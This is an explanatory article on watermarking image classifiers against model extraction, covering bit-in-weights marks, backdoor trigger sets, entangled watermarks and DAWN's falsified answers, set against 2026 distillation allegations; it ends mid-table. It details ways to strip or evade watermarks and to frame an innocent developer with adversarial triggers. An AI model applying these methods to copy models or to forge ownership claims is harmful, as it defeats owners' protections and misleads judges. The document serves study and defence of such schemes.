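# Watermarking image classifiers against model stealing, and what happened when the idea was carried to text generation

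## Copying a model through its interface, and what a watermark must prove

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. It is also called model stealing or, for language models, unauthorised distillation. The model being queried is the source model, and the model trained on its answers is the copied model. A watermark against extraction is a secret pattern that the owner puts into the source model or its answers, hoping that any copy will pick it up. The owner can later look for the pattern in a suspect model, which may or may not be a copy.

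Image classifiers sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers reported several watermarks for these models that survived when the model was copied. Researchers could not apply those schemes to text generators unchanged, but they reused some of the ideas in language models by moving the mark to a different place.

Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes watermarking as a way for owners to recognise a stolen model and claim ownership of it. A watermark does not prevent theft, and Boenisch grants that owners may never be able to prevent it entirely.

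### The accusations of 2026

Developers routinely train a small "student" model on the outputs of their own large "teacher" model to get one that is cheaper to run. This accepted form of copying is called distillation. The dispute is over training a student on the outputs of someone else's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that three Chinese laboratories had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints at about the same time. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI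 complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini. By September the alleged numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleged that between May and July Alibaba had drawn over 151 million exchanges and Moonshot over 23 million, and that DeepSeek had drawn over 12.1 million in two weeks of July.

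In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce denied this and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency made similar accusations against several Chinese developers in a joint advisory, and that the ministry dismissed the claims as groundless. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

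*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' complaints that there was no evidence for the Kimi K3 claim. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and traces of shared infrastructure, with corroboration from other companies in some cases. These records are evidence about who queried its models, but they are weaker evidence about what went into any particular released model, and outsiders cannot check them. A watermark in the copied model would be evidence about what went into it, and a court could repeat the test if the owner handed over the key. Anthropic reported no such test in its February statement.

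### From queries to a copy

An extraction attack needs only black-box access, which means that the thief sees only the model's outputs. In Boenisch's description, the thief first gathers inputs that resemble the source model's training data. These inputs don't need labels, so street photographs would be enough for copying a road-sign classifier. The thief then sends each input to the source model, records the output, and trains a new model on these pairs until its outputs are close to the recorded ones. The thief pays for the queries but not for the data collection, cleaning and labeling that the owner paid for.

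Someone stealing a model may want a copy that agrees with the source model on every input, including its mistakes (fidelity extraction), or only one that performs the same task well (task accuracy extraction). Many watermarks are deliberate oddities in the source model's behaviour, and a thief who wants only task accuracy loses nothing if the copy lacks them.

The interface determines what the thief can record. Some classifiers return a hard label, which is the single most probable class, such as "stop sign". Others return a soft label, which lists the probability of every class, such as stop sign 0.90, yield 0.07 and speed limit 0.03. Soft labels reveal far more per query. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, whereas a soft label contains nine independent numbers.

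The usual training rule makes the consequence for watermarks plain. The thief minimises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the source model's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the copy's. For soft labels this loss is smallest when the copy's probabilities equal the source model's exactly. For a hard label one $p_k$ is 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose the owner raises the 0.07 to 0.09, and lowers the 0.90 to match, according to a secret rule. A thief with soft labels trains that change into the copy. A thief with hard labels gets "stop sign" either way.

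### What a text generator gives away

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes the text so far and computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into next-token probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. Three candidates with scores 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 1$, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1.

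The thief ordinarily receives the finished text without the probabilities, though some interfaces also return figures for a few leading tokens. Training then runs over the whole generated sequence. For an answer made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the thief minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log q(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which rewards the copy for giving high probability to each token in turn, given everything before it. An answer of 500 tokens thus amounts to 500 hard labels, each for a slightly longer input.

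Sampled tokens are also hard labels, but they are chosen at random. A classifier returns its top class every time, whereas at $T = 1$ a token with probability 0.24 appears in about a quarter of the answers that reach that point. Long passages almost never repeat exactly, so a thief can't estimate the probabilities for one context by counting. But a copy trained on a great many answers averages over similar contexts, and its probabilities move towards the source model's even though the thief never saw them. Sampling watermarks, which let a secret key influence the choice of token, depend on this effect.

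Some thieves may not train on the text at all. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives a score for each. A student trained this way gets scores from the source model but produces its own sentences, so a mark in Claude's choice of words would presumably not reach it.

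### Why a mark in the weights can stay behind

Boenisch sorts watermarks into two broad families by where the owner puts them. The owner can write the mark into the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training. The mark might be, for instance, a string of bits that can be read from chosen weights. Or the owner can train the model to give unusual outputs on a secret list of inputs, called a trigger set, and later test a suspect model on the same inputs.

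Extraction defeats a watermark stored in a model's weights even if the thief doesn't try to remove it. The thief trains new weights, perhaps in a network of a different size and shape, using only the recorded answers as a guide. Many different settings of the weights produce the same answers. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. The answers therefore do not determine a bit string stored at set positions in that list, and training on them does not push the copy to reproduce it. Even if the copy did contain the string, the owner would need access to the copy's weights to read it, and a thief who sells the copy through an interface will not grant that.

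A trigger set marks a model's behaviour, so the watermark may carry over to a copy trained on the model's answers, but it may not. Large networks have spare capacity, which lets them learn odd answers to the triggers alongside their real task. If none of the thief's queries resemble a trigger, the thief never records an odd answer for the copy to learn. Boenisch therefore warns that the watermark may be weaker in the copy even before the thief takes any countermeasure.

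Stealing the weight file is a separate attack from copying a model through its interface. An insider or intruder who takes the file also takes every mark in it, and must then remove the marks deliberately. In exact parameter recovery, a third kind of attack, the attacker chooses queries so that the outputs can be solved, like equations, for the model's parameters or for facts about its design. Researchers have worked out the width of the hidden layers in commercial language models this way. An owner can weaken this attack by slightly altering the scores behind the outputs, but a thief who trains on finished text doesn't need precise scores.

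### Four demands that pull against each other

Boenisch lists eight requirements for a model watermark. Four matter most against extraction.

The watermark has to survive the thief's training, which the owner does not control. The thief picks the inputs, the network and the number of passes over the data, and may mix in data from other sources.

A watermark must also have little effect on users. A secret trigger set hardly affects paying customers, who will seldom send a trigger by accident. But a watermark in the model's answers does affect them, because the owner cannot tell which customer is the thief and so has to alter honest customers' answers too.

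The mark must also be hard to notice or remove. A thief who can identify the marked answers can discard them before training, and one who works out the pattern can train the copy not to reproduce it.

Finally, the test must rarely flag an innocent model as stolen. Boenisch points out that a test that returned "stolen" for every model would detect every theft but be useless. The share of innocent models that a test wrongly flags is its false positive rate.

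No scheme meets all four requirements without a trade-off. A stronger pattern is more likely to survive copying, but it is also more likely to damage the model's answers and be noticed by the thief.

An owner who wants to persuade a court must also rule out forgery. Any classifier gives strange answers to some inputs, so a dishonest claimant could search a rival's model for them and later present them as triggers. Boenisch's remedy is to tie the mark to the owner's identity, for example by including a digital signature in the watermark or the trigger data.

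### When a match counts as evidence

Suppose the owner of a ten-class classifier has secretly assigned a random class to each of 20 trigger images. If a suspect model outputs the assigned class for 8 of them, its watermark success rate, the share of triggers that produce the chosen output, is 40 per cent. Whether this is strong evidence of copying depends on the rate expected from an independently trained model.

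A hypothesis test makes the comparison exact. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the suspect model has no connection with the source model and matches each trigger with probability 1/10, independently of the others. Such a model would match 2 triggers on average. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed:

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{20} \binom{20}{k} (0.1)^k (0.9)^{20-k} \approx 0.0004$$

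About one innocent model in 2,400 would match that well by chance. Four matches would have given a p-value of 0.13, which is too high to support an accusation.

A p-value is the probability that an innocent model would give a result at least as extreme as the suspect's, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. Its interpretation also depends on how many models the owner has tried. An owner who screens a thousand innocent models and accuses whenever the p-value falls below 0.01 should expect up to ten false accusations.

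Owners can often detect a watermark that survives only in part if they use enough triggers. For example, a copy might match each trigger with probability 0.3. With 20 triggers, the owner needs 7 matches to keep the chance that an innocent model would match as many below 0.01, and this copy reaches 7 only about 39 per cent of the time. With 100 triggers, the owner can set the threshold at 19 matches, which an innocent model reaches about once in two hundred trials and the copy reaches more than 99 per cent of the time.

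This reasoning assumes that an innocent classifier gives a trigger the owner's label with probability 1/10, but the real rate may be different. If the triggers are photographs of cats with a small sticker, and the owner labels them "dog", innocent classifiers may well answer "dog" more than one time in ten, because models that learned from similar pictures make similar mistakes. The owner has to measure the rate on independently trained models instead of calculating it from the number of classes. With language models, it is also less clear what counts as "innocent". A developer who trains on public web pages may include text that other people generated with the source model. A test could then correctly detect the watermark in a model whose developer never queried the source model.

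## Trigger images trained into the classifier

The first watermarks for neural networks were a response to stolen files. Researchers in 2017 often shared trained models as downloads, and Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, 2017) thought that app stores for trained models might follow. They wanted owners to be able to recognise a model after someone had downloaded it, adapted it and passed it on.

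### Bits in the weights

One watermarking scheme hides a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier. The layer has many filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across the picture. The owner averages the filters into one list of numbers, $w_1, \dots, w_M$, so that a thief can't scramble the mark by reordering the filters. The secret key is a table of random numbers $X_{ji}$ with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, the owner computes $\sum_i X_{ji} w_i$ and records 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

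Writing the bits into a finished network damaged it. When Uchida and colleagues changed the weights enough to get every bit right, the error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, rose from 8.04 to 10.57 per cent. They therefore write the bits during training, by minimising

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

where $E_0$ is the classifier's usual loss, $E_R$ measures how far the sums are from spelling out the owner's bits, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second term. A large network can do its task about equally well with many different settings of its weights, and the extra term steers training towards a setting that contains the message. With a 256-bit message the error rate was 7.97 per cent, no worse than without one.

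All 256 bits of the mark were still correct after further training (fine-tuning), and after the researchers set the smallest 65 per cent of the marked layer's weights to zero. When they zeroed 80 per cent, two bits were wrong. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) also reports good robustness when the zeroed weights are chosen at random.

A watermark in a network's weights doesn't help against extraction, because the thief trains new weights. Uchida and colleagues trained one network on another's answers, but only as a way for an owner to insert the mark without the original labels. They did not test whether a thief's copy would contain it. They conceded that severe changes to the structure of a stolen network might make the mark unreadable.

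### Backdoors as proof of ownership

In 2018 two groups replaced the marked weights with trigger sets. Both adapted the backdoor, an attack in which someone trains a model to give a chosen wrong answer to certain inputs.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, were concerned with customers who buy a trained model and then resell it or give it away. Their trigger set is 100 abstract images, each assigned a random class, such as "automobile". During training they added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the resulting classifier gave the assigned label to all 100 triggers, while an unmarked classifier did so for 7, about as many as by guessing. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 93.81 per cent with the watermark and 93.42 per cent without it.

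A stolen model keeps this mark through much further training. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models for as long as the original training had taken, and triggers included from the start remained roughly intact. Triggers added to an already trained network were easier to remove. The researchers also retrained a marked CIFAR-10 model for a different image collection and then restored its original output layer. The model still gave 72 per cent of the triggers their assigned labels.

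The scheme also guards against forged ownership claims. Before any dispute, the owner publishes cryptographic commitments to the triggers and their labels. Nobody can read the committed contents until the owner reveals them, and the owner can't change them after publication. Someone who later searches a rival's model for odd answers and claims them as triggers has no earlier commitment to back the claim.

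*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018), by Zhang, Gu and colleagues at IBM, considers a thief who runs a stolen model behind an online service. It proposes three kinds of trigger, one of which adds meaningful content to the original training data. In an IBM patent by four of the same researchers, including Gu and Huang, the owner tests the service by sending it a picture that contains the pattern and checking whether it returns the planted label, which differs from the true one. Marc Stoecklin, one of the four, told VentureBeat that this was the first robust way to prove that someone had stolen a model (*IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*).

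That claim is reasonable for stolen files, the case both groups had in mind, where the suspect is running the owner's own network, perhaps with some retraining. But the proof that Adi and colleagues give for their mark does not cover extraction. They prove that nobody can remove the mark in much less time than it takes to train an accurate model from scratch. Their definition of a hard-to-remove backdoor excludes attackers who have the time and labelled data to train from scratch, because such attackers can always produce an unmarked model. An extraction attacker does train from scratch, using labels from the source model.

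### Why triggers disappear in a copy

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, demonstrated the problem on a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which in ordinary use lie between 0 and 1. It should answer 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner's secret trigger is $x_2 = -1$, which never occurs in ordinary use, and the network should then answer 1 whatever $x_1$ is. The source model is

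$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 2 - 1\big)$$

The function $R$ keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, while $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The answer is 1 when the total inside the brackets is positive.

With ordinary inputs nothing inside an $R$ is negative, so the total is

$$x_1 + 2x_2 - (x_2 + 2) + 1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

which is positive when the two inputs add up to more than 1. With the trigger, $R(x_2)$ is 0 and $R(x_2 + 2)$ is 1, so the total is just $x_1$, and the network answers 1 for any $x_1$ above zero.

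The thief queries the source model with ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers. Jia and colleagues obtained this copy:

$$y = \sigma\big(0.96R(x_1) + 0.54R(x_2) + 0.54R(x_2) - 1\big)$$

On ordinary inputs the copy's total is $0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2 - 1$, which is almost the source model's rule. With the trigger, both terms in $x_2$ drop out and leave $0.96x_1 - 1$, which is never higher than $-0.04$, so the copy outputs 0. When $x_1 = 0.8$, for example, the source model's total is 0.8 and the copy's is about $-0.23$, so their outputs are opposite. The thief did nothing to remove the mark. The copy lacks it because the source model's two terms in $x_2$ add up to a straight line between 0 and 1, and the copy learned that line in a simpler way that gives different results below zero.

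The unit $R(x_2 + 2)$ contributes to ordinary answers as well as to the trigger. Jia and colleagues chose it to show that a watermark can disappear even when the source model uses the same unit for both.

A trained classifier may use almost entirely separate units for its task and for the triggers. Jia and colleagues trained a classifier with 32 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. To make the triggers, they put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of some digits and changed the labels. They then recorded how often each unit was active. The marked digits activated fewer units than ordinary digits did, and different ones. A larger network with four layers showed a similar split. They conclude that training roughly divides such a classifier into two sub-models, one for the task and a smaller one for the triggers. Ordinary queries reveal only the first,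 so a thief can copy the task without the triggers. The spare capacity that makes this possible also lets an owner add triggers with little loss of accuracy.

An owner can avoid this problem by marking the answers to ordinary queries, as the schemes DAWN and CosWM do. Jia and colleagues kept the trigger set, but trained the classifier to recognise triggers using the same features it uses for ordinary images.

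### Entangled Watermark Embedding

Their method, Entangled Watermark Embedding, trains a classifier to represent trigger inputs and ordinary inputs alike, a property called entanglement. They assume the thief has the source model's training images but not the labels, and knows the network's design and that it contains a watermark. The thief does not know the trigger or the settings used to train it into the model.

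The owner first chooses a source class and a target class, then adds a small pattern to pictures from the source class and trains the model to put these triggers in the target class. For example, the model might learn to label a handwritten 3 with a white square as a 5. All the triggers get the same wrong label, whereas Adi and colleagues drew a random label for each. The pictures can also come from outside the task, such as handwritten digits for a classifier of clothes. The pattern must not make a source picture look like the target class. A horizontal bar across the top of a 1 turns it into something like a 7, so a classifier that wasn't stolen might well label it a 7 too.

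Next, the owner uses a measure of entanglement, given below, to choose where to put the pattern. The gradient of this measure with respect to the picture gives a map of how strongly each pixel affects it. The owner slides the shape of the pattern across the map and places the pattern where the match is strongest.

The owner can then adjust the triggers further, using steps of the form

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f)$$

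which move every pixel a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $f$. In some steps $f$ is the loss of a separate, unmarked classifier for the target class, so that innocent models become less likely to give the owner's answer. In others $f$ is the measure of entanglement, so that the triggers become easier to entangle. This adjustment is optional, but Jia and colleagues used it in their main experiments.

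The measure itself is the soft nearest neighbour loss. It takes $N$ images in two groups, here the triggers and the ordinary images of the target class, and compares distances within a group with distances overall:

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / T}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activations that image $i$ produces in one layer of the network, and $y_i$ is the image's group. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance, and is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling text. The numerator includes only neighbours from the same group, while the denominator includes all neighbours.

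Suppose a trigger has one other trigger at a squared distance of 1 and one target-class image at a squared distance of 4, with $T = 1$. The fraction is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^{-4}) \approx 0.95$, so this trigger adds about 0.05 to the sum. If training moves the target-class image to a squared distance of 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.69. A high value therefore means that the groups overlap.

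The owner wants good classification and a high soft nearest neighbour loss at the same time, so the combined loss subtracts the second from the first:

$$L = L_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l} \mathrm{SNNL}_l$$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, the sum runs over the network's layers $l$, and $\kappa$ controls how much accuracy the owner will risk for a stronger watermark. Each layer has its own temperature, which the program adjusts during training.

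Training alternates between the two aims. The model trains on $r$ batches of ordinary data with $\kappa$ set to zero, then on one batch of triggers mixed with target-class images, all with the target label and with $\kappa$ above zero. With the extra batches, the model trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

Jia and colleagues checked the effect of entanglement by plotting the last hidden layer's activations in two dimensions. The marked digits formed their own cluster when the model was trained with plain triggers, but overlapped with the target class when it was trained with entanglement. The hope is that a copy that learns to recognise real 5s will also learn features that the triggers activate. But the thief trains new units on the source model's outputs without receiving its internal units, and the toy network lost its mark despite a shared unit. Entanglement in the source model therefore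 does not guarantee that a copy will carry the mark.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it triggers and compares the watermark success rate with the false positive rate, which here means the share of triggers that an unmarked model puts in the target class. A t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. For ten classes, the researchers assumed a false positive rate of 10 per cent. They considered this cautious because the rates they measured were often much lower. Under that assumption, 30 queries are enough for 95 per cent confidence if the success rate is above 23 per cent, while a rate of 18.74 per cent requires just under 100.

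At 95 per cent confidence, the test would wrongly flag up to one in twenty models that were not stolen, so an owner would want a stricter threshold and more queries before accusing anyone. Because all the triggers share one pattern and one wrong answer, their results are less independent than those for triggers with random labels. A model that was not stolen but misclassifies one marked picture as the target class will probably misclassify many of them.

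### What survived extraction

In the main experiment, the source model labelled its own training data, and the thief trained a new network on those labels with ordinary cross-entropy. Jia and colleagues compared entangled triggers with plain ones, which they trained into the model using only cross-entropy, following Adi and colleagues. The tests covered MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and Speech Commands (recordings of ten spoken words).

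The table gives percentages. The success rates are net of the rate for unmarked models. The paper does not define the spreads after the ± signs.

| Data | Source accuracy, plain / entangled | Success in source, plain / entangled | Success in copy, plain | Success in copy, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03 / 98.91 | 99.98 / 99.9 | 0.31 ± 0.23 | 65.68 ± 10.89 |
| Fashion MNIST | 90.48 / 90.31 | 98.76 / 87.83 | 8.96 ± 8.28 | 58.1 ± 12.95 |
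| Speech Commands | 98.11 / 97.5 | 98.67 / 96.49 | 3.55 ± 1.89 | 41.65 ± 22.39 |
| Fashion MNIST (ResNet) | 91.64 / 88.33 | 75.6 / 94.24 | 5.68 ± 11.78 | 24.63 ± 17.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | 85.82 / 85.41 | 19.9 / 25.74 | 7.83 ± 14.23 | 18.74 ± 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet) | 54.11 / 53.85 | 8.37 / 67.87 | 8.31 ± 15.1 | 21.55 ± 9.76 |

On average, 38.39 per cent of the entangled mark and 5.77 per cent of the plain mark survived copying. The result is clearest on MNIST, where both source models had learned their triggers almost perfectly and both copies were about 98.8 per cent accurate. About two thirds of the entangled mark remained after copying, but the plain mark was gone.

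The CIFAR results are much less convincing. On CIFAR-10 the spreads of the two methods overlap widely, and a copy one spread below the entangled average would have a net success rate of only about 6 per cent. The plain mark was also weak before anyone copied the model, so copying had little of it to remove. Its net success rate in the source was 19.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 8.37 per cent on CIFAR-100, either because the source had not learned the triggers properly or because unmarked models often gave the same answer. The entangled mark's 21.55 per cent on CIFAR-100 is easier to distinguish from chance, because guessing among 100 classes succeeds only 1 per cent of the time.

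The classifiers in these two tests were also inaccurate for their type. They reached about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 54 per cent on CIFAR-100, whereas Adi and colleagues reached over 93 and over 73 per cent with a ResNet of the same depth. The results don't show how well entanglement would work in a classifier accurate enough that someone would want to steal it.

Entanglement reduced the source models' accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points. Most of that came from the ResNet on Fashion MNIST, which lost 3.31 points. The other five models lost about 0.3 points on average.

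### Attempts to remove the mark

Jia and colleagues also tested whether a thief could remove the watermark after copying the model. Pruning, which deletes the units that ordinary data rarely activate, is a natural defence against backdoors because plain triggers rely on such units. It worked badly against entangled triggers, as the thief had to lose more than 40 points of accuracy to push the watermark's success rate below 20 per cent. Fine-pruning, in which the thief also retrains the remaining units on the source model's answers, was more effective, but the success rate was still around 20 per cent in the thief's best case, with half the units removed.

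Another defence, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that pictures from other classes can reach with unusually small changes, a common sign of a backdoor. It flags a model whose anomaly score exceeds 2. On Fashion MNIST, the model with the plain mark scored 8.84 and the model with the entangled mark scored 1.24, so Neural Cleanse flagged only the first.

The most direct attack reverses the entanglement. Jia and colleagues gave the thief every secret except the choice of source and target class. The thief guessed a pair, made triggers for it, and trained the copy to keep those triggers apart from the target class. On Fashion MNIST, this lowered the watermark's success rate from 48.81 per cent to 22.82 per cent after a wrong guess and 6.34 per cent after a right one. On MNIST, the rate fell from 41.62 per cent to 30.14 per cent after a wrong guess and 0.08 per cent after a right one. Ten classes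 give 90 possible pairs, and they argue that training a model for each would take too much work to make the theft worthwhile. But a thief who knows this much might find the pair with much less work by sending candidate triggers to the source model and looking for unexpected answers.

The thief can also leave the mark in place and block the test. A detector that examined the copy's last hidden layer caught 99.93 per cent of the triggers on Fashion MNIST, so a thief could answer those queries at random. The detector also mistook some ordinary pictures for triggers, which lowered accuracy by 7 points, a loss some thieves might accept.

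Two further attacks failed. In one, the thief added a second watermark to the copy to dispute ownership. Fine-pruning on the source model's answers erased the thief's mark after removing less than 10 per cent of the units, but left the owner's mark in place. In the other, the thief adapted a copied classifier of German traffic signs to American ones. Retraining only the final layers left the mark unaffected. Retraining all the layers began to weaken it at high learning rates, but the copy lost what it had learned from the source model before it lost the mark. The watermark's designers chose these attacks themselves, and other researchers later tried stronger ones.

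### Depth, classes and settings

Jia and colleagues report that entanglement is difficult in residual networks. Marked pictures share almost no features with the target class, and the residual connections pass these differences directly to later layers. Using a larger $\kappa$ to force the marked pictures and the target class together can make the model misclassify ordinary pictures of both classes. Deep networks without residual connections could still entangle their triggers, so depth alone was not the obstacle. For the ResNets, the researchers took triggers from outside the task, such as photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10, because entangling those reduced accuracy less.

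Results got worse as the researchers increased the number of classes on CIFAR-100. They suspect that having more clusters in the network's internal representation makes it harder to bring two chosen ones together without disturbing the rest.

The mark's survival and the classifier's accuracy also depend on the settings. On Fashion MNIST, copying could erase the mark if the owner trained on more than three ordinary batches for each trigger batch, and accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than one. A moderate $\kappa$ gave a success rate of about 40 per cent with little loss of accuracy, while larger values raised the success rate towards 100 per cent but greatly reduced accuracy. On Speech Commands, many combinations the researchers tried left almost no mark in the copy.

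The choice of classes had a similar effect. The researchers trained and copied models for all 90 pairs of source and target class on three datasets. The copies were always accurate, but for some pairs the mark was weak. Pairs that looked more alike tended to give a stronger mark on Fashion MNIST, but there was no clear pattern on Speech Commands. An owner can't tell from the source model alone which settings will work, since the mark's success rate on that model may be close to 100 per cent either way. The owner has to copy the model and test the copy for each combination of settings, which is practical for a small digit classifier but much less so for a large model.

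## Marks placed in the classifier's answers

Entangled triggers must carry over to the copy even though the thief never trains on them. DAWN and CosWM avoid this difficulty by altering the classifier's answers, so that the thief trains the copy on the watermark. DAWN returns wrong answers to a small share of queries and does not change the model. CosWM adds a small cosine wave to every answer, and the owner must also train the model with the wave in place.

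### False answers to a few queries

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) puts a small program between the classifier and its customers. For each query, the program computes whether to falsify the answer and, if so, which wrong answer to give.

Both choices come from a keyed hash, a function that turns an input and a secret key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The hash is 256 bits long. The program reads the first 128 bits as a whole number $h(x)$ and falsifies the answer to picture $x$ when

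$$h(x) < r \times 2^{128}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that the owner wants to falsify. Suppose a thief sends 100,000 queries to an interface with $r = 0.005$. About 500 of the answers will be false, and the count will rarely be more than 50 away from that. Those pictures and their false labels form the trigger set.

The other 128 bits are the key that determines how to shuffle the classifier's highest probabilities. An answer of stop sign 0.90, yield 0.07 and speed limit 0.03 might become stop sign 0.03, yield 0.90 and speed limit 0.07. The shuffled answer still looks like an ordinary confident one, and a customer who receives only the top label gets "yield".

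The hash depends only on the key and the picture, so a picture gets the same answer every time, whoever sends it. Otherwise a thief could expose the false answers by asking twice. But any alteration to a picture changes the hash, so a thief might send several slightly altered versions of each picture and discard the pictures whose answers disagree. Szyller and colleagues therefore suggest hashing a coarse summary of the picture. They take the activations from a middle layer of the source model and reduce each one to a single bit, recording whether it is above or below its median. In a test on handwritten digits, at least about 85 per cent of the triggers kept the same summary and the same label under small perturbations. In their other experiments they hashed the pictures themselves.

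### The ownership test and its confidence bound

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the triggers and counts how often its answer differs from the planted one. The test declares the model a copy if the share of mismatches is below a tolerance $e$. If an unrelated model with $m$ classes matches each planted label with probability $1/m$, its chance of failing this test on $n$ triggers, and so looking like a copy, is

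$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor en \rfloor} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i} \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}$$

where $i$ is the number of mismatches.

Szyller and colleagues want this chance to be below $2^{-64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, even when the owner compares the suspect with the triggers of a million clients, so the chance of error in each comparison must be a million times smaller. With ten classes and $e = 0.5$, they calculate that 109 triggers are enough, because an unrelated model would match 55 or more of them with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-26}$. With 256 classes, 27 triggers are enough. The owner sets $r$ to the number of triggers divided by the fewest queries that could produce a useful copy.

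Clients send different images, so they receive different triggers. The owner keeps a list of each client's triggers and publishes timestamped commitments to the list and the source model. If a suspect model's answers match a client's list, this points to that client as the thief. A trusted judge runs the test, checks the commitments, and confirms that the source model answers the triggers differently from the suspect model.

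Clients can't avoid the watermark by pooling their answers, because the pooled data contains the same false answers that a single client would have received. But each client's list of false answers is shorter, so the owner must falsify more answers to keep every list long enough to identify a client. For a classifier with 256 classes, Szyller and colleagues calculate that an owner could identify 35 colluding clients with a loss of accuracy below 1 per cent. Anthropic's allegation of February 2026 involved about 24,000 accounts. With that many accounts, each list would be too short to identify anyone, but an owner who had linked the accounts by other means could combine their lists.

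The probability of $1/m$ is an approximation. The shuffle moves probability among the source model's most likely classes, so if the source model is wrong about a picture, the shuffle may happen to put the correct class on top, and an accurate unrelated model would then match it. This matters most for a classifier that is often wrong. The 50 per cent threshold allows for many such matches, but the true chance of a false accusation is probably higher than the formula gives.

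The formula also doesn't account for a dishonest owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which two of DAWN's designers co-wrote, describes how an owner could frame an innocent developer. The owner picks some pictures, computes the false labels that the key assigns to them, and alters each picture almost imperceptibly until the owner's model gives the false label. Such pictures, known as adversarial examples, often fool other models trained on similar data. The owner registers them as triggers received from a client and waits for a rival to release a model. The commitments are genuine and predate the rival's model, so the timestamps don't expose the fraud.

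The judge's check on the source model would catch the simplest version, because that model now gives the planted labels too. But Liu and colleagues point out that the owner can retrain the source model afterwards to classify the altered pictures correctly. They report that, in realistic configurations, false claims succeeded against every ownership scheme they tested.

### Results against two extraction attacks

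Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two published attacks. In PRADA, the thief starts with a few real pictures, generates many synthetic ones from them, and records hard labels. In KnockOff, the thief sends the classifier 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, records soft labels, and uses them to retrain a network already trained on ImageNet.

The first three rows of the table describe PRADA attacks, and the last three describe KnockOff attacks. All figures are percentages except the trigger counts.

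| Data and network | Triggers needed | Answers falsified | Source accuracy | Copy accuracy, without / with DAWN | Triggers matched by copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 109 | 0.426 | 98.71 | 95 / 78.93 | 100 |
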